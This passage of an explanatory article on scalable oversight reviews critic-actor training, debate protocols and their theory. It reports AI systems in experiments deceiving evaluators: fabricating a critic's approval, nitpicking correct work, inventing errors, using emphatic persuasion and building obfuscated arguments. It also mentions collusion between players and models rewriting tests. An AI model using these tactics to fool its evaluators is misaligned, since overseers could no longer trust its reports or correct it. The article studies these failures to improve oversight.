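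But letter 9 may already be finished, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 positions or be absent, which gives k + 2 possible orders. Adding these up over every subset of the first seven letters gives 704. The actor added imagined remarks from both other participants to its wrong answer, including a statement that the critic could find no flaws. The evaluator repeated the faulty argument and approved it.

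The actor stopped impersonating the critic when a real critic took part, though it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. A claim that the critic found nothing is less convincing when the critic's actual objection follows it.

Tricks of this kind work on almost any problem, and a further experiment suggests that this makes them easy to learn. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on the answer key did much better on those problems than on new ones, while the model trained on the evaluator's approval showed a much smaller gap. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince an evaluator carries over to new problems more readily than learning to solve them. If so, the actor could learn to use a trick everywhere after it succeeds on a few problems.

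### What the critic learned

At its best, the critic worked as its designers intended. In one problem, the actor had to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8, where both sums are built from ratios of three positive numbers. The actor derived a lower limit for the first sum and calculated the product there, which gave about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that no three positive numbers reach that limit. The evaluator worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough to the actor's answer that a reader could easily have missed the error.

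The critic also objected to correct solutions. When an actor solved a problem about logarithms in a geometric sequence, the critic flagged a supposed contradiction in a special case. The evaluator checked the case, found it sound and approved the solution.

Instructions to act as an "Honest Broker" did not prevent such attacks, because the critic was rewarded for raising even a small doubt. Suppose the evaluator gives a correct solution all eight votes when the critic concedes, so the critic gets no reward. If the critic instead objects that the problem doesn't specify whether a number is real or complex, and one vote changes, its reward is 1/8. Such objections rarely won the critic a majority, but any gain in reward makes them more frequent. Although an instruction affects which critiques the model tries at the start of training, the reward determines which ones it keeps producing.

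The actor and critic also seem to have stabilized during training. The researchers matched actors from one stage of a run with critics from slightly earlier or later stages. The actor kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved against a fixed actor until about 25%. They saw no clear sign of the two sides repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same skills, which Irving and colleagues had warned might happen in such games. This check covered one run, with critiques limited to 100 words.

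### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early tests without a word limit, the critic won with long critiques that exploited the evaluator's bias toward length, and the actor's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar training curves and peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the actor's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers think that, with current models, the players in this kind of training will exploit the evaluator unless something restricts them.

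In terms of the earlier argument, a limit of k words shrinks the set of critiques available to the critic. If V(a) is approval after the strongest critique of any length, and V_k(a) is approval after the strongest critique of at most k words, then

V_k(a) ≥ V(a)

for every action. A limit can therefore only raise approval, for bad actions as well as good ones. It helps if misleading critiques need more words than true ones. For the hospital, a single sentence is enough to point out that plan B deletes the old records before anyone has checked the copies, whereas a false case against plan A might need several pages of confusing detail. Under a limit, A could recover from 0.10 to 0.70 while B stays near 0.20.

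The word limit does harm when the correct critique is long. If plan B were dangerous only because of how three technical appendices interact, the critic might need 400 words to show it. With a limit of 150 words, the evaluator would not understand the problem, so B could keep its original approval of 0.9 and training would favour it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. It may have been mild in their experiments, since a few sentences are usually enough to explain one wrong step in a competition problem. Flaws that take longer to explain are more likely in the work that people most want critics for, such as research or long contracts.

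Wells and colleagues also found that the actor's accuracy rose with a critic, but their evaluator's verdicts got worse. They used open Qwen and Llama models, easier problems and a looser limit on the critic.

### A weaker evaluator and a rebuttal

The researchers weakened an evaluator by turning off its private reasoning, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They used it to compare three formats: the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and the solution with a critique and the actor's rebuttal.

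In three-turn training, each turn depends on those before it, so for each problem the system picked one turn at random and generated the earlier turns once. It then wrote several versions of the chosen turn, continued each to a verdict, and updated the model only on that turn. This trained the model to write solutions, critiques and rebuttals in equal proportion.

The weakened evaluator's verdicts were most robust when it was given a rebuttal and least robust when it was given only the solution, and the actor's accuracy followed the same order. Training against the weakened evaluator with a rebuttal produced an actor nearly as accurate as training against the standard evaluator with only a critique. In preliminary tests with the standard evaluator, a rebuttal did not help, presumably because its verdicts were already robust.

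A rebuttal lets the actor answer a misleading critique before the evaluator decides. In one case, the actor had correctly solved a pair of equations, but the critic vaguely urged the evaluator to examine a derivative. The actor replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the evaluator approved the solution. But the actor also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic in its rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues count the better verdicts as tentative support for extra turns, though the critiques and rebuttals were not what they had hoped for.

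They also say that reward hacking gets worse when the evaluator is weaker than the actor. Their experiment cannot isolate the cause, because weakening the evaluator both made it worse at judging and widened the gap between it and the actor. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two effects by training small Qwen models on school mathematics against a range of evaluators, without a critic. One planned comparison paired a 0.5-billion-parameter actor with a 3-billion-parameter evaluator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter actor with a 7-billion-parameter evaluator. The 3-billion-parameter evaluator had the larger lead over its actor, yet its actor fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

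Across all 12 pairs, evaluators that were better at recognising correct answers before training were fooled less thoroughly. Wang cautions that 12 pairs are too few to rule out an effect of the gap between evaluator and actor, and only one pair had an evaluator smaller than its actor. If the finding holds for larger models, developers should care more about how well an evaluator judges than about how far it trails the actor. The finding would also fit the rebuttal result, where the format that gave the evaluator the most help made a difference only when the evaluator was poor.

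### Players told to mislead

In another variation, the researchers told the actor to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. In one solution, it correctly showed that its method failed in every case it tried, then gave an answer anyway. Accuracy started much lower than usual, but in most conditions training raised it to about the same peak as before. The actor's solutions also became indistinguishable from those of an actor with ordinary instructions.

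This is probably because solving the problem is an easier way to earn approval than hiding a mistake. With a weakened evaluator and no critic, the actor spent about the first fifth of training learning to ignore the instruction, then began to exploit the evaluator as usual.

The researchers also told the critic to mislead by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The critic's reward discourages defending wrong solutions, which loses votes, but attacking correct ones can win votes. So with the weakened evaluator, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors until training ended. The evaluator's verdicts got worse, but the actor's peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions.

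This last result supports the view that a dishonest critic can still train a good actor. But the experiment is a limited test of safety, and Kenton and colleagues call it a mild one. A model that misleads because it was instructed to has no aim of its own to protect, and can stop misleading as soon as this is no longer rewarded. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a model that had already learned to deceive.

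### Does the critic itself need training?

Training a critic along with the actor adds cost and complexity that a ready-made critic would avoid. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics, which did not adapt as the actor changed, and the results were no better than the baseline and sometimes worse. They infer that the critic has to learn alongside the actor.

That conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that optimising the critic added almost nothing. But Arcadia's simulations only select among outputs a model already produces, so they cannot capture a critic that learns to respond to new tricks. The frozen-critic runs are also preliminary, and the researchers give no figures for them. It is therefore still unclear whether the benefit comes from adversarial training or just from having a second opinion.

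Two simpler changes to the baseline failed. The first had the evaluator pick the better of two solutions, so that a correct solution might expose an incorrect one. The actor exploited this even faster, because the evaluator often based its choice on something other than correctness. The second made the actor write numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because formatting took up capacity that the model needed for mathematics.

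### Knowing the answer and conveying it

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training, which could mean the critic had reached the limit of its ability to recognise errors. To check, the researchers froze the actor and trained only the critic, using the answer key in two ways.

Under the first reward, the critic judged each solution itself and was rewarded for being right. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well on new problems. Under the second, it was rewarded when the evaluator reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack incorrect ones. Its reward rose only slowly. The two rewards measure different things, so their levels are not comparable, but the critic seems to have recognised more than it could convey to the evaluator.

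Kenton and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may have been too noisy to teach the critic which explanations work, or too resistant to changing its vote. Noise alone could slow learning considerably. If a good explanation raises the chance of a correct vote from 75% to 80%, and the reward averages eight votes, the critic would need about 70 attempts with good explanations and 70 with weaker ones before the improvement was twice its standard error. When the reward instead comes from checking the critic's own verdict against an answer key, one attempt shows whether that verdict was right.

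*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) presents a formal analysis in which small errors in the evaluator's feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy. It also finds that making the players compete can be worse than having them cooperate. A critic rewarded for correct verdicts is closer to a cooperating player, but in practice it learned slowly, so even with cooperation, a critic is still hard to train through an unreliable evaluator.

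This result may help explain why training with a critic fell short of the ceiling. If a critic can win by nitpicking, training does little to make its explanations clearer. If it is rewarded for explaining the truth instead, training provides little information about which explanations succeed. Making the critic better at mathematics would not solve either problem.

### Does the critic's honesty matter?

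In a post accompanying the paper, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney", although a prosecutor would be closer, since the critic's job is to attack. A lawyer argues one side as forcefully as possible, and the court does not expect an impartial account. After training, developers keep only the actor's first answer. On this view, the method works as intended if the actor's answers improve, even if the critic lies.

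The experiments give this argument some support, since the actor learned to solve more problems even though the critic nitpicked and bluffed. The researchers also think the critic's advantage of writing second helps, because the actor must write a solution convincing enough to withstand an objection tailored to it.

But the same post reports that the critic fell short of the comparison with a lawyer. It used capital letters, insisted that the evaluator must reject the solution and called flaws catastrophic and irrefutable. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the critic was exploiting the evaluator, in which case the method has moved some of the reward hacking from the actor to the critic. Their word-limit result shows that the critic's dishonesty can matter a great deal, since accuracy collapsed when the critic had room to exploit the evaluator freely. Dishonesty is therefore acceptable only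 as long as the evaluator can still tell strong arguments from weak ones.

They want an accurate reward mainly because they worry that a model rewarded for exploiting mistakes in supervision, for example by rewriting the tests for its own code, may become more willing to behave badly in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A critic could prevent it by catching such behaviour in the actor. But the problem is more serious when one model plays both roles, because each successful bluff by the critic also rewards the deployed model for misleading its evaluator.

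The comparison also assumes that the lawyer wants to win. Kenton and colleagues accept that two misaligned players could collude, and they rely on starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to do so.

### Beyond competition mathematics

Using mathematics problems may have made the critic's task harder, because only the final answer counted. An evaluator that accepted a valid objection to one step might still have to solve the problem itself to judge the answer, which removes much of the benefit of having a flaw pointed out. Critiques could be more useful than these results suggest on tasks where one flawed step is enough to reject the work.

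In other respects mathematics was easier, because an evaluator can test a claim about an equation by calculating, as it did with the logarithm problem. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to recognise on tasks like judging whether a research proposal is worthwhile, which can't be checked by calculation.

Their actor and evaluator also came from the same family of models, and other evaluators may respond differently. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite claims about unfamiliar technologies. Reading the debates raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among AI evaluators, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Nobody trained the debaters to win, so the experiments tested how well evaluators use arguments but not how well they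 would withstand a trained critic.

For fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues propose training with a small actor and evaluator, then measuring the results with a stronger model in place of ground truth. This would reveal tricks that fool only the small evaluator, but miss any that fool the stronger model too, as the invented refusals did in experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

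## How would recursive evaluation or debate close the gap?

An evaluator who can't tell whether a critique is sound needs help judging the critique as well as the action. Irving and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which an alleged flaw may itself have a flaw that someone must point out, and so on. Recursive evaluation uses AI help at each level until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle.

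### From a disputed plan to a single date

In the hospital example, plan A is good, but a critic can lower approval from 0.8 to 0.15 by falsely claiming that the plan will lose patient records. Suppose the actor can now reply, and points out that the old system keeps every record until staff have checked the copies. The critic answers that the supplier will switch the old system off on 7 March, a week before the check ends. The actor then cites a clause on page 212 of the supplier's contract, under which the supplier must keep the old system running until 31 March. The evaluator may be unable to assess the whole plan, but can check the date on page 212.

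If the clause restores approval to 0.8, the false claim earns the critic only 0.2. The honest complaint about the two extra weeks earns 0.3, so the critic now does better by being honest. But this holds only if the actor's defence succeeds more than about 85% of the time, because with a success rate of r the false claim earns 0.85 − 0.65r on average.

The same narrowing can confirm a real flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine a coder AI that writes a large change to a program and a reviewer AI that checks it. The reviewer says one function returns a wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only the step that calls a shared library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can look up the version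 number without understanding the rest of the code.

With one rebuttal r, approval of an action after best play on both sides is

min_c max_r J(a,c,r).

When the actor can rebut critiques, a good action no longer has to withstand each one unaided, because the actor only needs an answer to it. But exposing a bad action now takes a critique that no rebuttal can overcome, and a misleading rebuttal may hide a real flaw. An extra level of debate therefore helps only if the new claim is easier to check than the one before it.

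### Building the evaluator's help

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains the evaluator's helpers one level at a time. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that the first agent learns from human feedback alone. People then use that agent to help them judge the next one, which trains on a harder task, and so on. For the hospital, the first agent might learn to find the contract clause that governs a shutdown date, since people can judge its answers unaided. It could then help people judge claims about the timetable, and an agent trained on those judgements could help them judge whole plans.

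Recursive evaluation requires a chain of tasks, each easy enough to judge with help from the level below. It also requires accurate rewards at every level, because an agent trained on bad feedback will give bad help. If each of five levels corrupts 5% of judgements and no later level repairs them, about 23% of the final judgements are affected. *AI Alignment* adds that people would need tools for inspecting the insides of reward models and agents to prevent deceptive behaviour, which feedback alone might not reveal.

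Iterated amplification also builds on easier problems, but nobody has to score a finished answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) constructs the training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems. In the notation of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), M is a model and Amp(M) is a person answering a question with M's help. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), which improves M and therefore Amp(M), and then repeat the process.

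To judge whether plan A could lose records, the person might ask M whether the copying program handles every type of file, whether staff check the copies, and when the old system shuts down. The person combines the answers into a verdict, and M learns to give that verdict directly. The method does not reward critics for winning. Christiano and colleagues showed that it could learn complex behaviour on algorithmic tasks without an outside reward.

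Amplification requires people to split hard questions into easier ones and combine the answers. Irving and colleagues point out that this fails if there are too many potentially relevant subquestions for a person to find the right ones. They suggest training an AI to ask the questions that best expose inconsistencies in the answers, which makes amplification resemble debate.

### The debate game

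In the simplest version of debate, two AIs see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the evaluator then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, but both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. A critic whose reward is 1 − J(a,c), however, loses reward if it agrees with a correct answer.

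Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement might change the evaluator's mind, so the debate should continue until one debater sees no further statement that could change the verdict, even if the evaluator feels sure earlier.

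This debate leaves out most of what one could say about Alaska and Bali, but that may be acceptable. Suppose an actor supports a claim with ten others, all of which must be true, then supports each of those with ten more, and continues for six levels, ending with a million claims. If the original claim is false, at least one of the ten directly below it must be false, and the critic can choose that one. After six such choices, the evaluator has a single false claim to check. If a capable critic follows the branch it considers weakest and finds nothing wrong, that path is evidence for the whole argument.

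A game of Go provides the same sort of evidence. The best opening move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, but a novice can count the score at the end of one game between strong players and conclude that the winner probably played better. This inference depends on players being held to their moves. Likewise, a debater who answers the point about Bali by switching to Hawaii should lose, because otherwise debaters could abandon refuted arguments without penalty.

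On some questions, debate also needs less from the evaluator than amplification does. Suppose a person wants to choose the best of 1,024 destinations but can compare only two at a time. Amplification would split the choice into ten levels of pairwise comparisons. In a debate, the first AI names a destination and the second wins if it can name a better one, so two statements are enough.

### What debate can decide in theory

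The theory replaces the human evaluator with a program H that reads the debate and picks the winner. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in P and NP.

The debater arguing for "yes" can force a win exactly when

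∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent says next, there is a reply x₂, and so on, until H decides "yes". An older theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form with a suitable H and a polynomial number of turns. Irving and colleagues conclude that optimal play lets a polynomial-time evaluator decide any problem in PSPACE. An evaluator who just reads one proposed proof can decide only problems in NP.

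One example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose the actor claims seven. It must divide its total between the two halves of the range, and the critic picks the half with the false count.

| Range in dispute | Actor's count | Actor's division | True division | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
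| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The evaluator checks that the actor's numbers add up, then sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rejects the claim. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate takes 30 rounds, and the evaluator still tests only one number.

Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy. The result assumes that debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power and that the evaluator follows its rules without error. A human evaluator may hold on to a false belief whatever the debaters say, or lose track of a debate in which each step is simple. The central assumption, that refuting a lie is easier than defending it, can also fail for reasons unrelated to the evaluator.

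### Answers that change between branches

The critic in the prime example knows exactly what each count means. Ordinary language is less exact, so a dishonest actor can change what a word means depending on which claim the critic disputes. Suppose the actor defends plan B, the flawed hospital plan, by saying that the software checks every copy before deletion and that the check would reveal any damage. If the critic disputes whether a check takes place, the actor says that the software counts the files. If the critic disputes whether the check would reveal damage, the actor says that the software compares their contents. Each answer sounds fine in its own branch, but no single check both takes place and would reveal any damage.

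*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) describes a proposed repair called cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which branch the debate has taken, so it can't fit its answer to the branch. If it gives one consistent meaning of "check", the critic attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the critic shows the evaluator the contradiction. With language models, developers can get the same effect by removing the later messages before asking the question.

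An early experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much commitment can matter. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and a classifier judged the debate from only the few pixels they revealed. One program was honest, and the other tried to make the classifier choose a wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Classifier alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
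|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how often the classifier, or the honest side in a debate, was right. Making the liar name its digit first accounted for most of the gain with four pixels and about half of it with six. The programs could not lie about a pixel, which made the honest side's task easier than it would be in a verbal debate.

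In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proof that the answer is yes in exponential time. Such a proof can be far too long for anyone to read. The result still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find an error anywhere in the proof.

### When refuting a lie takes too much computing

The critic needs the true counts to pick the right half of the range in the prime example. The best known method for counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 200. The actor can make up a false count immediately, so with realistic computers, refuting the lie takes much more computation than telling it.

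*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires debate to take little work for both the honest debater and the evaluator. In the paper's simplest protocol with cross-examination, the actor writes out every step of its work, the critic names one step it considers wrong, and the evaluator checks only that step. If the calculation takes T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

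Human judgement is rarely so exact, and another of their theorems allows for answers that vary. Suppose an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its method is flawed. The actor must estimate how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, and might say 75%. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study. The actor wins if about three quarters of them agree it is flawed.

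Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long calculation. The theorem therefore assumes that if no estimate is off by more than ε, the final probability changes by less than Kε, where K limits how sensitive the result is to these errors. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the work. Even with K = 1, however, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × log 100 judgements of the disputed step, or about 20 million. The proof was designed to show how the number grows, so a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

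The theorems also assume that the AIs can predict human judgements accurately, and that the actor can write out its full argument in a form that people could check with enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some of the questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the second assumption may be too demanding. An AI might reach a conclusion through a short calculation that only it can follow, while the version that people can check is too long to produce. If the length of the checkable version grows as the cube of the length of the original, a 10,000-step calculation would take a trillion steps to write out.

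Competition between debaters may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly efficient protocols with only one AI, which has to prove its work to the evaluator. But debate was attractive for arguments too long to write out in full because two AIs could explore just a small part of the tree of arguments.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people, they found a serious problem with exploring only part of an argument. The debaters argued about physics questions that confused the evaluators. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

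A dishonest debater can make a false argument whose error the honest debater can't locate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. Fast tests show that it isn't, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors that neither side knows. If the honest debater picks a range at random, the dishonest one splits it again.

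A dishonest debater can use a general method that needs no special mathematics. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so exactly one of them is false, but a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The dishonest debater can then defend each of the two statements the same way. After 20 rounds there are about a million statements, only one of them false, so any one the evaluator checks will almost certainly be true.

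The evaluator can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest debater can then claim that there must be a flaw somewhere, and to the evaluator this looks much the same as an honest debater objecting to an obfuscated argument. But if the evaluator accepts every argument in which nobody can locate a flaw, obfuscated arguments succeed. In the physics debates, the evaluator often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single small step to side with the honest debater, and it is hard for a person to be that confident.

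Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example itself to defeat debate, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard and that failing to find a factor proves little. Their physics arguments contained no similar sign that a flaw would be hard to find. They could construct such an argument for every question they studied, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

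They conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can establish only what is in MA, the class of problems for which "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a fast randomised program can check. Debate then couldn't verify arguments far too long to write out. Amplification has a similar problem. If someone splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, the result may look just like the result of a good split unless someone unpacks the entire tree.

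Some long arguments are so robust that their conclusions are wrong only if many of their steps are. If such a conclusion is wrong, a random check has a good chance of finding an error, so it is safe to accept these arguments without searching for a single bad step.

### Letting the critic express doubt

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate, which uses this kind of robustness. The actor, whom they call the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The critic, or estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, but does not have to say which one is false. The actor then picks a subclaim and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges the claim that remains. If the actor named the right direction, it earns a reward in proportion to the critic's error.

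Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever the actor picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the actor does the same in the next round, the error is about 0.01. The actor can no longer win by hiding a flaw where neither side can find it, because the actor now has to know where the critic's probabilities are wrong. An honest actor does know, so if the critic doubts a true subclaim, the actor picks it, says that the probability is too low, and defends it.

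A dishonest critic could still defeat a good argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors.

For example, suppose two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and we accept the majority view. Errors would have to affect a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of those in favour, to overturn it. If ε is 1/4 and errors coincide in the worst way, the conclusion can fail with certainty, so ρ = 4. If an argument depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, a single error can overturn it, and ρ = 10.

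The main theorem guarantees an honest actor a minimum average reward against any critic, provided the actor has a stable way to split the problem and can answer every subclaim. If the actor is dishonest, some critic with comparable computing power can keep the actor's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. The protocol therefore errs on the side of caution, rejecting correct arguments that can't be put in a stable form, which may include many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for the mathematics and keeping debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

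The computing power is "comparable" only when there are few subclaims at a time, because the bound on the critic's size includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 128 for two subclaims but about ten billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

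*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. The critic can either show that the actor's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the actor loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the actor says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when at most 49 do. At least 17 of the actor's 66 subclaims must be false, so a critic that picks one at random has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one, even without knowing which they are.

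Over d levels, the chance of reaching a false claim that a person can check is at least 1/ρᵈ. The table shows this bound for three levels and the number of debates needed for a 95% chance of catching the actor.

| Support for each claim | ρ | Chance per debate | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of papers agree, majority decides | 4 | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| Ten subclaims, all needed | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
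| 50 of 99 papers agree, majority decides | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 370,000 |

If each claim rests on a majority of 99 papers, checking all the claims three levels down would mean reading about 970,000 papers. The saving is large when the evidence is lopsided but shrinks as it becomes more balanced. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. To verify more delicate arguments, researchers would need to know something about how people judge.

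Given this lower bound, these protocols may suit a research plan whose value depends on many weak and partly independent pieces of evidence. They do not close the gap for a contract that fails because of one clause out of thousands, unless the critic can find that clause. All the protocols also rely on the final human judgement being correct, at least on average, so they offer no protection if people systematically misjudge even the simplest claims.

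### Would training find the honest strategy?

These theorems describe what happens when the debaters play well, but training may not produce debaters that do. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no theory that explains why two AIs trained against each other should converge on optimal play, and that even play close to optimal might not be honest. The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good critic exists by describing a procedure for constructing one, but nobody can run that procedure because it requires the true answers at every step.

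The usual reply is that self-play has produced superhuman Go and chess programs without any such theory. Kenton and colleagues also saw no clear sign that their actor and critic were forgetting and relearning the same skills. But the rules of Go determine the winner without error, so a Go program can't gain by misleading the scorer.

A better reply is to choose games in which the honest strategy is easier to learn. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the actor commits to a strategy and the critic finds the best response. The critic's best strategy may therefore change whenever the actor's does. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. They argue that training finds dominant strategies much more reliably, though they have not yet trained models with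 the protocol. Stable arguments also help because the critic catches false claims more often, which gives it more to learn from.

Finally, developers may be able to detect some failures. They can ask the evaluator's opinion after each statement, and if it is still changing sides at the end, the debates are too short or the evaluator can't follow them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a developer can judge whether training succeeded from the actor's average reward, which falls below a known threshold if the actor can't support its answers with stable arguments. That works only if the critic is performing close to its best, because an actor can also earn a high reward by giving wrong answers to a weak critic. To check, a developer could freeze the actor and train the critic further. If the actor's reward drops, the critic was too weak. If it stays high, the actor may be right, or training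 may again have failed to find the critique that would reveal its error.

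## Do further rounds of argument help in practice?

A rebuttal lets the actor answer a false objection, but it also gives the actor a second chance to mislead the evaluator. Experiments have given conflicting results about which effect is larger. A longer exchange did as well as a single critique in some, better in others, and worse in a few.

### Debates over hidden texts

The early experiments tested whether debate helped an evaluator answer questions about a short story. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and two-turn debates between people, but neither significantly improved the evaluators' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues' review of earlier work. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues let only the debaters read the story. In that setup, debate helped the evaluators when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they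 were GPT-4. The evaluators began with no strong opinion, so the experiment did not test whether debate can overcome a prior belief.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between AIs helped the evaluator, again with a hidden story. The advantage shrinks when the evaluator can read the story too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from the debaters finding relevant passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested debate on tasks where the evaluator sees everything, such as mathematics and programming. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the evaluator answer alone. Rewarded critiques are more like these tasks than the hidden-story ones, because the evaluator can normally see the whole action and needs help checking it.

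None of those experiments trained the debaters to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to do so. Two copies of the model defended different answers to a question about a hidden story. Each gave an opening statement, read the other's, and then gave a second statement. The evaluator was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, and its confidence in a debater's answer determined that debater's reward. Training the debaters raised the evaluator's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a model to argue without an opponent produced no such gain.

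One of their comparisons isolates the value of replying. The evaluator read arguments for both answers, but neither side had seen the other's. This closed most of the gap between debate and hearing only one side, so the replies accounted for only a smaller part of debate's benefit. But the models that made these arguments had trained without an opponent, so they may also have argued less well.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

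The most detailed test of extra rounds comes from Arcadia Alignment, which selected among samples instead of training. For each question, the actor wrote 50 solutions, the critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution, and the actor wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. The evaluator scored all 50,000 complete exchanges.

The calculation works backwards, as in the version with critiques alone, but it now starts by favouring the rebuttals that raise approval most. The researchers can set the strength of selection separately at each level, which is hard to do in real training. They judge the result by how often the selected solution is correct.

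Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both actor and critic in the main experiments, and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, was the evaluator. The researchers repeated the tests with other models in each role. They used 28 questions from three sources:

- LiveCodeBench, a set of programming competition problems;
- ARC-AGI-1, an earlier and easier set of grid puzzles than ARC-AGI-2;
- miniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

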